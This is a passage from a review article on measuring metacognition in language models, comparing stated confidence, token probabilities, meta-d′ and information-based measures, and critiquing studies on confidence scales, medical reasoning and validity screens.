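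If visible answers raise confidence in this way, a postdiction made after twenty of them should be too high, as ChatGPT's and Gemini's usually were. This match is only suggestive, because Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured confidence in one answer at a time from token probabilities, while Cash and colleagues collected written estimates of a total. Attachment to earlier answers also doesn't explain why Haiku's estimates fell. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides more direct support. It found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later keep an answer than of whether the answer was right.

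### Controls that would separate the explanations

A transcript reader estimates the score from the record of the chat. Giving the unaltered record to a fresh copy of the same model would show little, because the copy would repeat the original computation. The researcher should instead tell the copy that another system wrote the answers. If the estimate drops, the model's original post-task estimate was partly biased in favor of its own work.

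A different model of similar ability and a group of people should also read the record and estimate the score. If their estimates are as accurate as the original model's, the visible text is enough to make the postdiction. If the original model's estimates are more accurate over quizzes of varying difficulty, that model may have privileged access to its own state. In the drawing game, readers would need to see the sketches as well as the guesses.

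Psychologists have used this design with people. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues review, learners studied sentences over several rounds and predicted which ones they would recall. Listeners heard the learners' attempts at recall, while observers only read the sentences. In later rounds, hearing the attempts let listeners predict the learners' performance as well as the learners did, and both groups did better than the observers. In other experiments in the review, however, learners still predicted their own performance better than observers who knew their past results.

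Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a transcript-reader control on 100 programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One copy of a model wrote a solution, and a separate copy inspected it and estimated the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% when 35% of the solutions worked, Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% against 27%. A model can therefore be badly overconfident about finished work that it did not do in the same chat. GPT favored its own solutions by 23 points, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own, so a preference for a model's own output was not the general cause.

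Removing or altering the earlier ratings would test whether the model produces its postdiction by adding them up. The researcher keeps the questions and answers in the chat but removes the ratings or lowers each one by 20 points. If the postdiction falls in step with the lowered ratings, the model was mostly adding them up. Hiding the answers as well shows what the model would estimate from the questions alone. An estimate that stays the same through all these changes suggests that the model is giving a default number.

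Feedback would distinguish a lack of evidence from a failure to use it. Suppose the researcher marks ten of a model's twenty answers, and two of the ten are right. A sensible postdiction is two plus an estimate for the other ten, which should also be low if the questions are of similar difficulty. A model that still estimates 14 has contradicted the marks it was shown, since even ten right answers among the unmarked ones would give only 12. A lack of inner feeling could not explain that error. Gemini may already have failed a version of this test. Its practice round in the drawing game included five sketches with the correct answers. If it did as badly on those as on the main round, most of its chats contained five wrong guesses, each followed by the right answer, before it predicted a score of ten on the next twenty.

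## Telling right answers from wrong ones

In the drawing game, Gemini's estimate of its total score was far off, but it was fairly good at telling its right guesses from its wrong ones. Psychologists who speak of metacognitive ability usually mean this second skill, but it is hard to compare between respondents. Someone who is better at the task tends to get a higher AUROC even if she is no better at judging her answers. Steyvers and Peters raise this objection to Cash and colleagues' comparison of people and chatbots, which did not match the two groups for accuracy.

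### Answering, then judging the answer

Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, offers a way to separate the two skills. Suppose a respondent reads sentences and calls each one positive or negative. The theory represents her impression of a sentence as a number *x*. Positive sentences give higher numbers on average, but the two groups overlap, so she picks a cutoff and answers "positive" whenever *x* lies above it. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from her answers:

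$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is the share of positive sentences that she calls positive, *F* is the share of negative sentences that she calls positive, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. If *H* is 84% and *F* is 16%, *d′* is about 2.

She then makes a second decision, about how sure she is. An impression far from the cutoff is safer than one close to it. If the cutoff is midway between the groups, at *x* = 0, and both kinds of sentence are equally common, the probability that her answer is right is

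$$P(\text{right}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d'|x|}}$$

An ideal respondent would report exactly the probability that its answer is right. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) calls the answer the type 1 decision and the confidence rating the type 2 decision. A confident right answer is a type 2 hit, and a confident wrong answer is a type 2 false alarm. The AUROC used in earlier sections is the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible cutoff for "confident".

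The second decision depends on the first. If someone answers by flipping a coin, her right answers are flukes, and no amount of introspection could pick them out. Even an ideal respondent has an AUROC that rises with her skill at the task:

| *d′* | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal respondent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three respondents in the table use their evidence perfectly when they rate their confidence. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that the third has much better insight than the first.

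Meta-*d′* corrects for this. It is the *d′* that an ideal respondent would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual *d′* gives the M-ratio, a measure of efficiency. Suppose a respondent's answers show a *d′* of 2, but her ratings separate right from wrong only as well as those in the first row. Her meta-*d′* is 1 and her M-ratio is 0.5, so half of the evidence behind her answers is missing from her ratings. A low M-ratio doesn't identify the cause, because noise in the ratings and a shifting idea of what counts as "sure" both lower it.

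Fleming and Lau also point out that researchers can't calculate any of this from a single overall estimate, such as the ones Kruger and Dunning collected. A large gap between estimate and score could come from reluctance to admit a poor performance or from failure to recognize it. The same limit applies to a model's estimate of its score on a ten-question quiz.

### Efficiency in three models

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue that researchers should use meta-*d′* for AI systems whenever the task allows it. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three tasks with two possible answers: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences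 in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, with every sentence in a new conversation.

The M-ratios ran from 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings reflected most of the evidence behind the answers but never all of it. Four of the nine results show how the choice of measure can change a conclusion:

| Model | Task | *d′* | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
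| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

GPT-5 is much worse at assessing itself in the second task than in the first as measured by AUROC, but its M-ratio is practically the same in both. In the last two rows, DeepSeek has a higher AUROC than Mistral but a lower M-ratio.

Lower accuracy accounts for only part of the fall in GPT-5's AUROC. Its meta-*d′* was 2.77 in the first task and 2.00 in the second. An ideal, unbiased respondent with those values and a continuous rating scale would have AUROCs of about 0.88 and 0.80. GPT-5's observed AUROC in the second task was 0.73, probably because the models used the full five-point scale only in the first task, and tied ratings pull AUROC toward 0.5. A model's use of the scale can therefore affect AUROC separately from how well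 it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

The M-ratio also has faults. It assumes that the evidence lies on one dimension and forms two normal curves of equal width. It was long thought to be independent of accuracy and of a general tendency to give high ratings, but later work has challenged this. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, including AUROC and the M-ratio, on large sets of human data. All of them fell when Rahnev corrupted some of the ratings, as a valid measure should. However, many depended strongly on task performance, and most gave inconsistent scores when the same people took the test again. Psychology therefore has no perfect measure of efficiency for AI researchers to adopt.

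### Questions with no fixed options

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that meta-*d′* is not well defined for questions with more than two possible answers, which include most questions people ask chatbots. When a model answers "Who painted *Guernica*?" in its own words, it isn't choosing between two kinds of stimulus, so there is no type 1 *d′* to divide meta-*d′* by. If a researcher treats "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli, *d′* and meta-*d′* both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio, the M-ratio, is near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli had used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper and found that it mostly tracked a difference in spread between the confidence values of right and wrong answers.

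Cacioli's replacement is a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It gives the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}=\frac{H(\text{correct})-H(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

*H* is entropy, measured in bits. For a respondent who is right with probability *p*, it is

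$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when right and wrong answers are equally common, and 0 when every answer is right. In one of Dayan's examples, a person judged which way a striped patch tilted and got 855 of 998 trials right, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about any one answer. When she was confident, she was right on 415 of 420 trials (0.093 bits). When she was not, she was right on 440 of 578 (0.793 bits). Weighted by number of trials, the entropy in these two groups averages 0.499 bits, so knowing her confidence reduces the uncertainty by 0.094 bits, or 16%. The same fraction is 0 for Ana, who wrote "80%" next to every answer, and 1 for Ben, who wrote "99%" next to right answers and "95%" next to wrong ones.

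This measure does not assume normal curves or a fixed number of options, but accuracy still affects it. For the three ideal respondents in the first table, the share is about 0.06, 0.19 and 0.32, although all three have an M-ratio of 1. Dayan offers a second version that divides by the information an ideal respondent with the same *d′* would have, but that version again assumes a two-option task. The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the confidence scale, and small samples inflate it unless the researcher corrects for chance, as Cacioli did.

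Cacioli tested four small open models on 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperature settings, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence by the average log probability of the tokens in each answer, not by the models' own ratings. The table gives the results at a temperature of 1.

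| Model | Accuracy (TriviaQA) | AUROC (TriviaQA) | Share (TriviaQA) | Share (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat-tuned | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

Confidence was about twice as informative in the best model as in the worst. If a user kept only the half of the answers with the highest token probabilities, accuracy on TriviaQA would rise by 26 points for the base Llama model and by 17 for Gemma. Token probabilities were least informative on science and technology for all four models and most informative on popular culture for three of them. Gemma's share was 0.079 on science and technology and 0.275 on popular culture, so a single figure for "Gemma's self-knowledge" would hide most of the variation.

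Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, lowered accuracy in all four models, but the share hardly changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1 in three of them. Cacioli takes this as evidence that accuracy and the quality of the confidence signal are separate properties. In the fourth, the base Llama model, confidence became more informative as accuracy fell. Random sampling may explain this even if the model doesn't assess its own answers. When the program happens to pick a low-probability answer, that answer is often wrong, which by itself strengthens the link between probability and correctness.

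Earlier versions of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. This was their most striking result, and a scoring error had produced it. The scoring program rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, missing 53% of the answers that human judges accepted from one model and 26% from another. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its share fell from the highest of the four models to the third highest. The inverse ranking weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions, but with only four models neither outcome is strong evidence. Some of the scoring error remains. Cacioli also names Gemma in the abstract as the least informative model on both datasets, but in the table Mistral is lower on Natural Questions.

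The dispute over meta-*d′* is fairly narrow. Servajean and Servajean accept that applying it to open questions may break its assumptions, and they recommend caution with any comparison where accuracy differs and meta-*d′* can't be used. The two papers differ more in what they measured. Servajean and Servajean analyzed ratings that the models gave after answering, which are type 2 decisions. Cacioli analyzed the probability of the answer itself, which involves no second judgment and is closer to the evidence *x* behind the type 1 decision. Cacioli describes token probability as a measure of fluency and calls its link to correctness "monitoring" only in a functional sense. A high share in that experiment shows that an engineer could use the signal to filter answers, but not whether the model can use it.

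### Evidence in the question

Fleming and Lau assume that difficulty stays roughly constant from trial to trial. In a laboratory task with identical stimuli, a person's accuracy and confidence can vary only because of changes within the person, so a link between the two is evidence about self-monitoring. Question sets for language models almost never have such uniform difficulty.

The effect can be large. Suppose a respondent takes a two-option quiz with 68 trivial questions, which she gets right, and 32 on which she can only guess, of which she gets 16 right. She says "sure" for the trivial ones and "guessing" for the rest. Her accuracy is 84%, like that of the second ideal respondent in the first table. But only because she notices which questions are easy, her AUROC is 0.90 instead of 0.80, the share of uncertainty removed is 0.50 instead of 0.19, and her M-ratio would be above 1.

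This problem affects *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026). Nazzal wrote 45 fictional case descriptions of older patients and had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, decide whether each patient probably had an Alzheimer-type disorder or cognitive problems caused by depression. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favored one diagnosis and in whether that evidence was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Running each case with three versions of the prompt gave 135 trials, 108 of which had a right answer.

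The model got 93.5% of these right, with an average confidence of 78.4%. Its AUROC was 0.876 in the main analysis and 0.873 in a comparison with other models. Confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about 5 points when information was missing, but it did not fall reliably when the evidence conflicted. After adjustment for evidence strength, information quality and prompt format, confidence was still 5.15 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Nazzal concludes that confidence was more than a by-product of the evidence.

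That conclusion rests on seven errors. All seven came from cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's disease and conflicting or missing information, and since each case appeared three times, they involved at most five different patients. The adjustment did not account for which diagnosis the evidence favored. Average confidence was 2 to 3 points lower in those Alzheimer's cases than in the matching depression cases, so part of the 5.15 points may reflect the kind of case. If every rating is replaced by the model's published average for that kind of case, with twelve kinds in all, the AUROC is still about 0.86. This check is rough, because the averages include the ratings of the wrong answers, but it suggests that most of the discrimination comes from differences in confidence between kinds of case.

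Seven errors are also too few to estimate finer measures such as the M-ratio reliably. Nazzal's exploratory M-ratio is 0.31, based on a meta-*d′* of 1.07. An ideal respondent with that meta-*d′* would have an AUROC near 0.67, but the observed AUROC was 0.876. Nazzal also tested GPT-5.5 on the same cases. It made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined, although its confidence still varied with the evidence.

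Sensitivity to evidence is useful in a medical assistant, because a doctor would want it to be less confident when the memory tests are missing from the file. But this sensitivity is not enough to show metacognition, because a second doctor could read the same file and lower her own confidence for the same reason without knowing anything about the model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) adds that easy tasks, prompt templates and habits suited to a particular benchmark can all be mistaken for metacognition. Nazzal uses "metacognition" in a behavioral sense, to mean confidence that varies with the evidence and with correctness, and does not claim human-like reflection.

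A stricter test would run one borderline case a few hundred times, with random sampling turned on, and compare the model's ratings on runs where it chose correctly with those on runs where it did not. Since the text of the case would be the same in every run, any difference in ratings would have to come from something else. It could still come from the chosen answer, because anyone who knows the right diagnosis would rate the wrong one lower. The researcher would therefore also need ratings from another model that had read the case and the answer.

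### Two readings from one model

When two measures of a model's confidence disagree, it matters which one counts. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. The models gave the letter of their answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100, with no written reasoning before the letter or between the two. Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded the probability each model assigned to its letter. Because no reasoning came before the letter, this token probability avoids the problem that led Michael and colleagues to move theirs to an appendix.

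Stated confidence was high everywhere, with medians from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, and it said little about which answers were right:

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in all nine models, and the same held for exams in Chinese and French. For Llama 3.1 70B, 90% of the right answers and 72% of the wrong ones passed the best cutoff on stated confidence. With the best cutoff on token probability, 66% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones passed.

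In signal detection terms, information seems to be lost between the first decision, choosing a letter, and the second, rating confidence in that choice. The evidence that separates right answers from wrong ones is present when the model chooses, but most of it is missing from the rating. Some of the loss may occur because the models use so few numbers. They kept to multiples of 5, and Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that three values made up 78% to 92% of the ratings on a 0–100 scale. A model that writes only "90" or "95" can't report much about its confidence, even if its underlying estimate is good.

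These results fit a distinction that Steyvers and Peters draw between implicit and explicit measures of confidence. Token probability and output consistency are implicit, because an observer infers the confidence from them, while stated confidence is explicit. They argue that the gap between the two kinds of measure reflects the difference between what a model represents internally and what it can express. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the two explanations that follow when a model states a wrong answer with high confidence. The model may fail to recognize the error, or it may represent the uncertainty internally but not report it, because training on human ratings rewarded answers that sound sure.

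The MedQA results make the second diagnosis plausible but don't establish it. They show that a researcher with access to the probabilities can predict errors better than the model's stated confidence does, but they don't show that the process that writes the stated confidence can access those probabilities. Steyvers and Peters regard explicit reports as the true test of metacognitive confidence. Similarly, in human research, an observer may learn something from how long a person takes to answer, but psychologists don't conclude that the delay is the person's confidence.

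The word "overconfident" is therefore ambiguous unless a researcher says which measure of confidence it describes. A single model could resemble both Ana and Ben. Its stated confidence could be calibrated but useless for finding errors, like Ana's, while its token probabilities could be far too high but still identify every error, like Ben's. Bentegeac and colleagues saw a milder version of this in some of the larger models, where stated confidence had the lower calibration error but token probability was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

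Stated confidence is the relevant measure for a user who sees only the text, and for any comparison with people who gave ratings. A model that is overconfident in this sense gives misleading reports, either because it misjudges its answers or because it misreports its judgment. Calling a token probability overconfident requires a further assumption. The 0.95 is the chance that the model will produce the letter B at that point, and it measures the model's belief that B is correct only if the choice of letter depends only on what the model takes to be true. A preference for the first option listed, for example, would raise the probability of A without making the model any surer of the medical facts.

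## Changing the confidence scale and the wording of the request

A person who is 80% sure of an answer should be able to report that as "80" on a scale from 0 to 100, "16" on a scale from 0 to 20, or "fairly confident" from a list of phrases. If the confidence she expressed depended on the scale, a psychologist would doubt that her ratings reflected a settled judgment. Most of the model studies described so far used one scale and one wording, so part of their results may come from the models' habits with that format. Several experiments in 2026 tested this by varying the format.

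### Thirteen scales and six models

Dai and Wang tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two sizes of Meta's Llama 4 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The questions came from MMLU, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. After answering, each model gave its confidence as a whole number between two end points. The prompt always described the lower end point as "no confidence at all" and the upper one as "absolute certainty".

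On the usual 0–100 scale, no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers, and three values accounted for 78.2% to 92.1% of each model's ratings. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence rating of 95 on 42.1% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those, almost the same as its overall accuracy of 78%.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale's number of steps, lower end point, and range. The table gives the M-ratio, the measure of efficiency from signal detection theory, averaged over the six models.

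| Change | Scale | Average M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0–5 | 0.71 |
| | 0–10 | 0.78 |
| | 0–20 | 0.83 |
| | 0–50 | 0.78 |
| | 0–100 | 0.77 |
| Lower end point | 20–100 | 0.76 |
| | 40–100 | 0.68 |
| | 60–100 | 0.58 |
| Irregular range | 0–97 | 0.75 |
| | 0–73 | 0.70 |
| | 7–79 | 0.69 |
| | 14–86 | 0.69 |
| | 3–38 | 0.57 |

The 0–20 scale gave the best result for every model, with gains of 0.03 to 0.07 over the 0–100 scale. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the scale affected the confidence ratings rather than the answers. The gain was the same when the researchers turned on random sampling for two of the models and when they told GPT-5.2 to act as a careful forecaster.

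The 0–20 scale likely helps because "19" is a less habitual way of expressing confidence than "95", so the model has less of a default to fall back on. The smaller number of steps does not seem to explain the gain, because about 93% of the models' ratings on the 0–100 scale were already multiples of five, which give the same 21 levels as the 0–20 scale. The models used only a few of those levels on the longer scale. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's ratings was 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale, equivalent to about three equally common values, and 2.85 bits on the 0–20 scale, equivalent to about seven.

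The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Most of the questions had more than two possible answers, and Dai and Wang calculated both *d′* and meta-*d′* from the relation between confidence and correctness. Cacioli warned that this practice makes the M-ratio hard to interpret. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Gemini rated some wrong answers at 100, which limits its AUROC because no correct answer can be rated higher. The shares and accuracies that the article reports for each dataset put that limit below 0.64 on all three, even if Gemini's lower ratings sorted the remaining answers perfectly, but the article gives an average AUROC of 0.79. The clustering doesn't depend on these calculations, and other studies have found it too.

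### Round numbers in people and in models

People also prefer round numbers. Someone who says "80%" rather than "83%" usually has no finer sense of how sure she is, and her listener can infer this from the round number. Such rounding does little harm to a confidence test, since moving every rating to the nearest multiple of five changes each one by at most 2.5 points. The models' ratings lose much more information because the models give the same number to so many different questions.

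A model could prefer round numbers for a different reason than a person does. If a respondent rounds because its judgment is coarse, the rounding should depend on how finely the scale is divided. If it has a habit of writing certain numbers, the habit should persist on scales where those numbers have no special meaning. The irregular ranges test this. On a scale from 3 to 38, about a fifth of the whole numbers are multiples of five, but they made up 58% to 68% of the models' ratings. Between 8.6% and 21.2% of responses fell clearly outside the range. Even shortening the scale from 0–100 to 0–97, which removes only 98, 99 and 100, lowered the M-ratio by 0.02 in every model.

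These results suggest that the models have a habit of writing particular numerals, but there was no human group to compare them with. People might also favor 20 and 30 on a scale from 3 to 38, although they would probably go outside the scale less often. Dai and Wang attribute the models' preference to the frequency of round numbers in training text. As evidence, they report that two models assigned 92% and 94% of their probability to multiples of five when writing a rating. This mostly restates the finding, since a model that usually writes round numbers must assign them high probability. It doesn't show where the preference came from, and Dai and Wang did not count numbers in any training text.

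Dai and Wang also note that psychologists recommend five to seven response categories for people and attribute the limit to effort and fatigue, which should not restrict a model in the same way. The models did best with 21 categories. The comparison is loose because the human recommendation is based on the reliability and validity of ordinary rating scales, not on the M-ratio.

GPT-5.2 evidently followed the meaning of the confidence scale rather than choosing numbers purely from habit, though it still preferred some numbers. When the researchers reversed the labels so that the lowest number meant certainty, its M-ratio on MMLU fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. Assuming they reversed the scores to match, a model that kept writing 95 next to its best answers would have done badly.

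### How a format can create a bias

Human tests with two options often use a confidence scale from 50% to 100%, because a blind guess is right half the time. On a four-option quiz, the same scale would produce apparent overconfidence by itself. Suppose Eva has good reasons for her answers to 40 of 100 questions and gets 90% of them right. She guesses blindly on the other 60 and gets a quarter of them right, so her score is 36 + 15 = 51. If she could report 90% confidence in the first group and 25% in her guesses, her average confidence would also be 51%. On a scale that starts at 50%, the lowest she can report for her guesses is 50%, so her average becomes 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66%, and she appears overconfident by 15 points. On an easier quiz with only ten guesses, the same calculation gives 2.5 points. Eva judges her chances of being right accurately on both quizzes, so both the apparent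 overconfidence and the difference between hard and easy quizzes come from the scale.

The lower limit of the scale can also matter on two-option questions. A person who thinks her answer is probably wrong can switch to the other option before she rates it. A model can't erase an answer it has already written, so it needs a scale that includes values such as 10% to mark that answer as probably wrong. This problem is separate from the effect of random error near the ends of a scale, which complicated the debate over the hard-easy effect in people.

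A format can also interact with how researchers compute the scores. Dai and Wang rescale every rating so that the bottom of the range becomes 0 and the top 1. In one of their two analyses, they count a rating as high if its rescaled value is above 0.9. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It rates its confidence at 95 for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and at 80 for the other 40, of which 20 are right. It gives the same ratings whether the scale starts at 0 or at 60.

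| | 0–100 scale | 60–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled value of "95" | 0.95 (high) | 0.875 (low) |
| Rescaled value of "80" | 0.80 (low) | 0.50 (low) |
| Right answers rated high | 54 of 74 (73%) | 0 of 74 |
| Wrong answers rated high | 6 of 26 (23%) | 0 of 26 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

As measured by AUROC, the ratings separate right from wrong answers equally well on both scales, but an analysis based on the cutoff finds no separation on the 60–100 scale. Rescaling would also make the model's average confidence appear to drop from 89% to 72.5%, although its answers and ratings were the same. Part of the decline in scores on the 60–100 scale may therefore come from the analysis, especially for GPT-5.2 and the larger Qwen model, whose most common rating was 95. The analysis can't explain the whole decline, because Gemini's score also fell, and its most common rating was 100.

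Clustered ratings also make the expected calibration error sensitive to the choice of bins. Dai and Wang calculated it for GPT-5.2 on MMLU with ten bins of equal width and again with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. On the 0–100 scale, the error was 0.082 by the first method and 0.051 by the second. On the 0–20 scale, it was 0.054 and 0.048. Changing the scale therefore improved calibration by 0.028 or by 0.003, depending on the bins. For the larger Llama 4 model, the improvements were 0.033 and 0.003. Neither method suits these data, because equal-width bins combine different ratings, such as 90 and 95, and equal-count bins split hundreds of identical ratings arbitrarily. When a model uses only 15 to 28 different numbers, a researcher can give each number its own bin and report the accuracy for each.

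### What the model is rating

As in the ten-question quizzes, whether the rating comes before or after the answer determines what the model is rating, and a persona in the prompt can change the result. If the researcher supplies the answer, the model is rating an answer it may never have given itself.

Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that a model's confidence in an answer depends on how the answer is worded. They inserted an answer where the model would have written its own, and had the model write only the probability that the answer was correct. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of many answers, the models gave the main form 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative listed, although both were correct. Over all four sets, they gave a correct answer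 only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. The form of a correct answer thus affected confidence about twice as much as whether the answer was correct, although the two figures come from different sets of questions.

The main form was also closer to what the models would have written themselves, matching their own correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative. On questions that a model had got wrong, its own wrong answer received 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, even though the prompt did not say who had written either. This may be because familiar text looks more likely to be correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* changed who appeared to have given the answer, but its percentage prompts also changed "your answer" to "the answer", so the speaker and the wording varied together.

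Token probability has the same problem. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. When they replaced a bare question with the prompt that had originally produced the answer, average token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702, so which measure looked better depended on the text before the answer. The ranking reversed reliably in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt.

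### Screening for uninterpretable ratings

Someone who answers "true" to every statement on a personality test will get a score on every scale, but the scores don't measure personality. Psychologists call this tendency to respond the same way regardless of the question a response set. Tests such as the MMPI-3 and the Personality Assessment Inventory therefore include validity scales, which clinical psychologists check before reading the rest of the profile.

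Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, a single-author preprint from April, carried this procedure over to language models. Twenty models answered 524 questions. After each answer, they chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct. Cacioli borrowed six indices from the clinical tests and judged a model's ratings invalid if any of these conditions held:

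- The model kept at least 95% of its wrong answers.
- It withdrew at least half of its right answers.
- It withdrew at least half of its answers to questions on which at least 85% of the models kept theirs.
- It withdrew a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

Four models failed. In the table, a correlation of 0 means that the decision to keep an answer was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

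| Model | Main reason for failing | Correlation of keeping with being right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Withdrew most of its right answers | −0.798 |
| Gemma 1B | Withdrew right answers slightly more often than wrong ones | −0.031 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kept nearly all its wrong answers | −0.001 |
| Qwen 80B Think | Kept 97.4% of its wrong answers | 0.047 |

The other 16 models had an average correlation of 0.18. Cacioli presents the difference between the groups as independent support for the screen, but the difference partly follows from the screen's own criteria. If a model withdraws a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones, the correlation must be negative. Three of the four models failed the screen for this reason, so their correlations had to be negative.

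DeepSeek-R1 isn't "uninformative" either. Its correlation of −0.80 is stronger than that of any model that passed, so reversing its choices would give an excellent signal. It withdrew 94.6% of its right answers, and on 37.1% of them it withdrew the answer while betting that it was correct. The model may have misunderstood the instruction to keep or withdraw. Similarly, a clinical psychologist would set aside the profile of someone who had misread the answer key, without concluding that the person had no traits to measure.

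Passing the screen is also weak evidence. Cacioli tested it on eight artificial response patterns, and one that kept a random 80% of answers passed even though it contains no information about correctness. The screen catches extreme response sets, but a separate test has to show that the remaining ratings are informative. The result also depended on when the models made their choice. Twelve of the 20 models had inconsistent profiles between ordinary questions and those on which they first chose whether to answer, take a hint or decline.

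### The preregistered test on small models

A second single-author preprint from April, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), applied the screen to ordinary percentages. Seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 524 trivia questions with random sampling turned off and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli had preregistered predictions that at least four models would fail and that more than 60% of ratings would be 95 or higher. All seven failed, and on average 91.7% of their ratings were 95 or higher. Splitting the questions randomly in half gave the same classifications in both halves.

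The raw ratings are clearly saturated, meaning they crowd at the top of the scale. The classification "invalid" needs more care, because this version of the screen fails any model with more than 95% of its ratings on one side of 50. Ben, who wrote "99%" next to his right answers and "95%" next to his wrong ones, would fail even though his ratings identify every error. The seven models' ratings separated right from wrong answers much less well, with AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683, but the upper end of that range is well above chance. Researchers should therefore check the distribution and AUROC before discarding ratings because of a cutoff at 50.

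Cacioli also tested whether using ten verbal categories instead of numbers would improve the ratings. None of the seven models improved. However, the prompt included an instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above" but, as printed, no instruction to answer the question. Accuracy fell below 5% in five models (six, according to the abstract), and the other two mostly gave responses that the program could not read. The test therefore can't show whether words work better than numbers.

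Cacioli emphasizes that the failure is specific to the combination of model, prompt and task. Kim and Kang tested five models, including three of the same ones, with a prompt that requested a best guess and a probability between 0 and 1. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 over their four datasets. Models may also contain information about whether their answers are correct that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. Cacioli's preprint *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested another small model, Gemma 3 4B, and found an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence and 0.805 for a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity at the end of its answer. A saturated scale is thus a reason not to interpret the ratings, but it doesn't show that the model lacks this information.

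### Agreement between numbers and words

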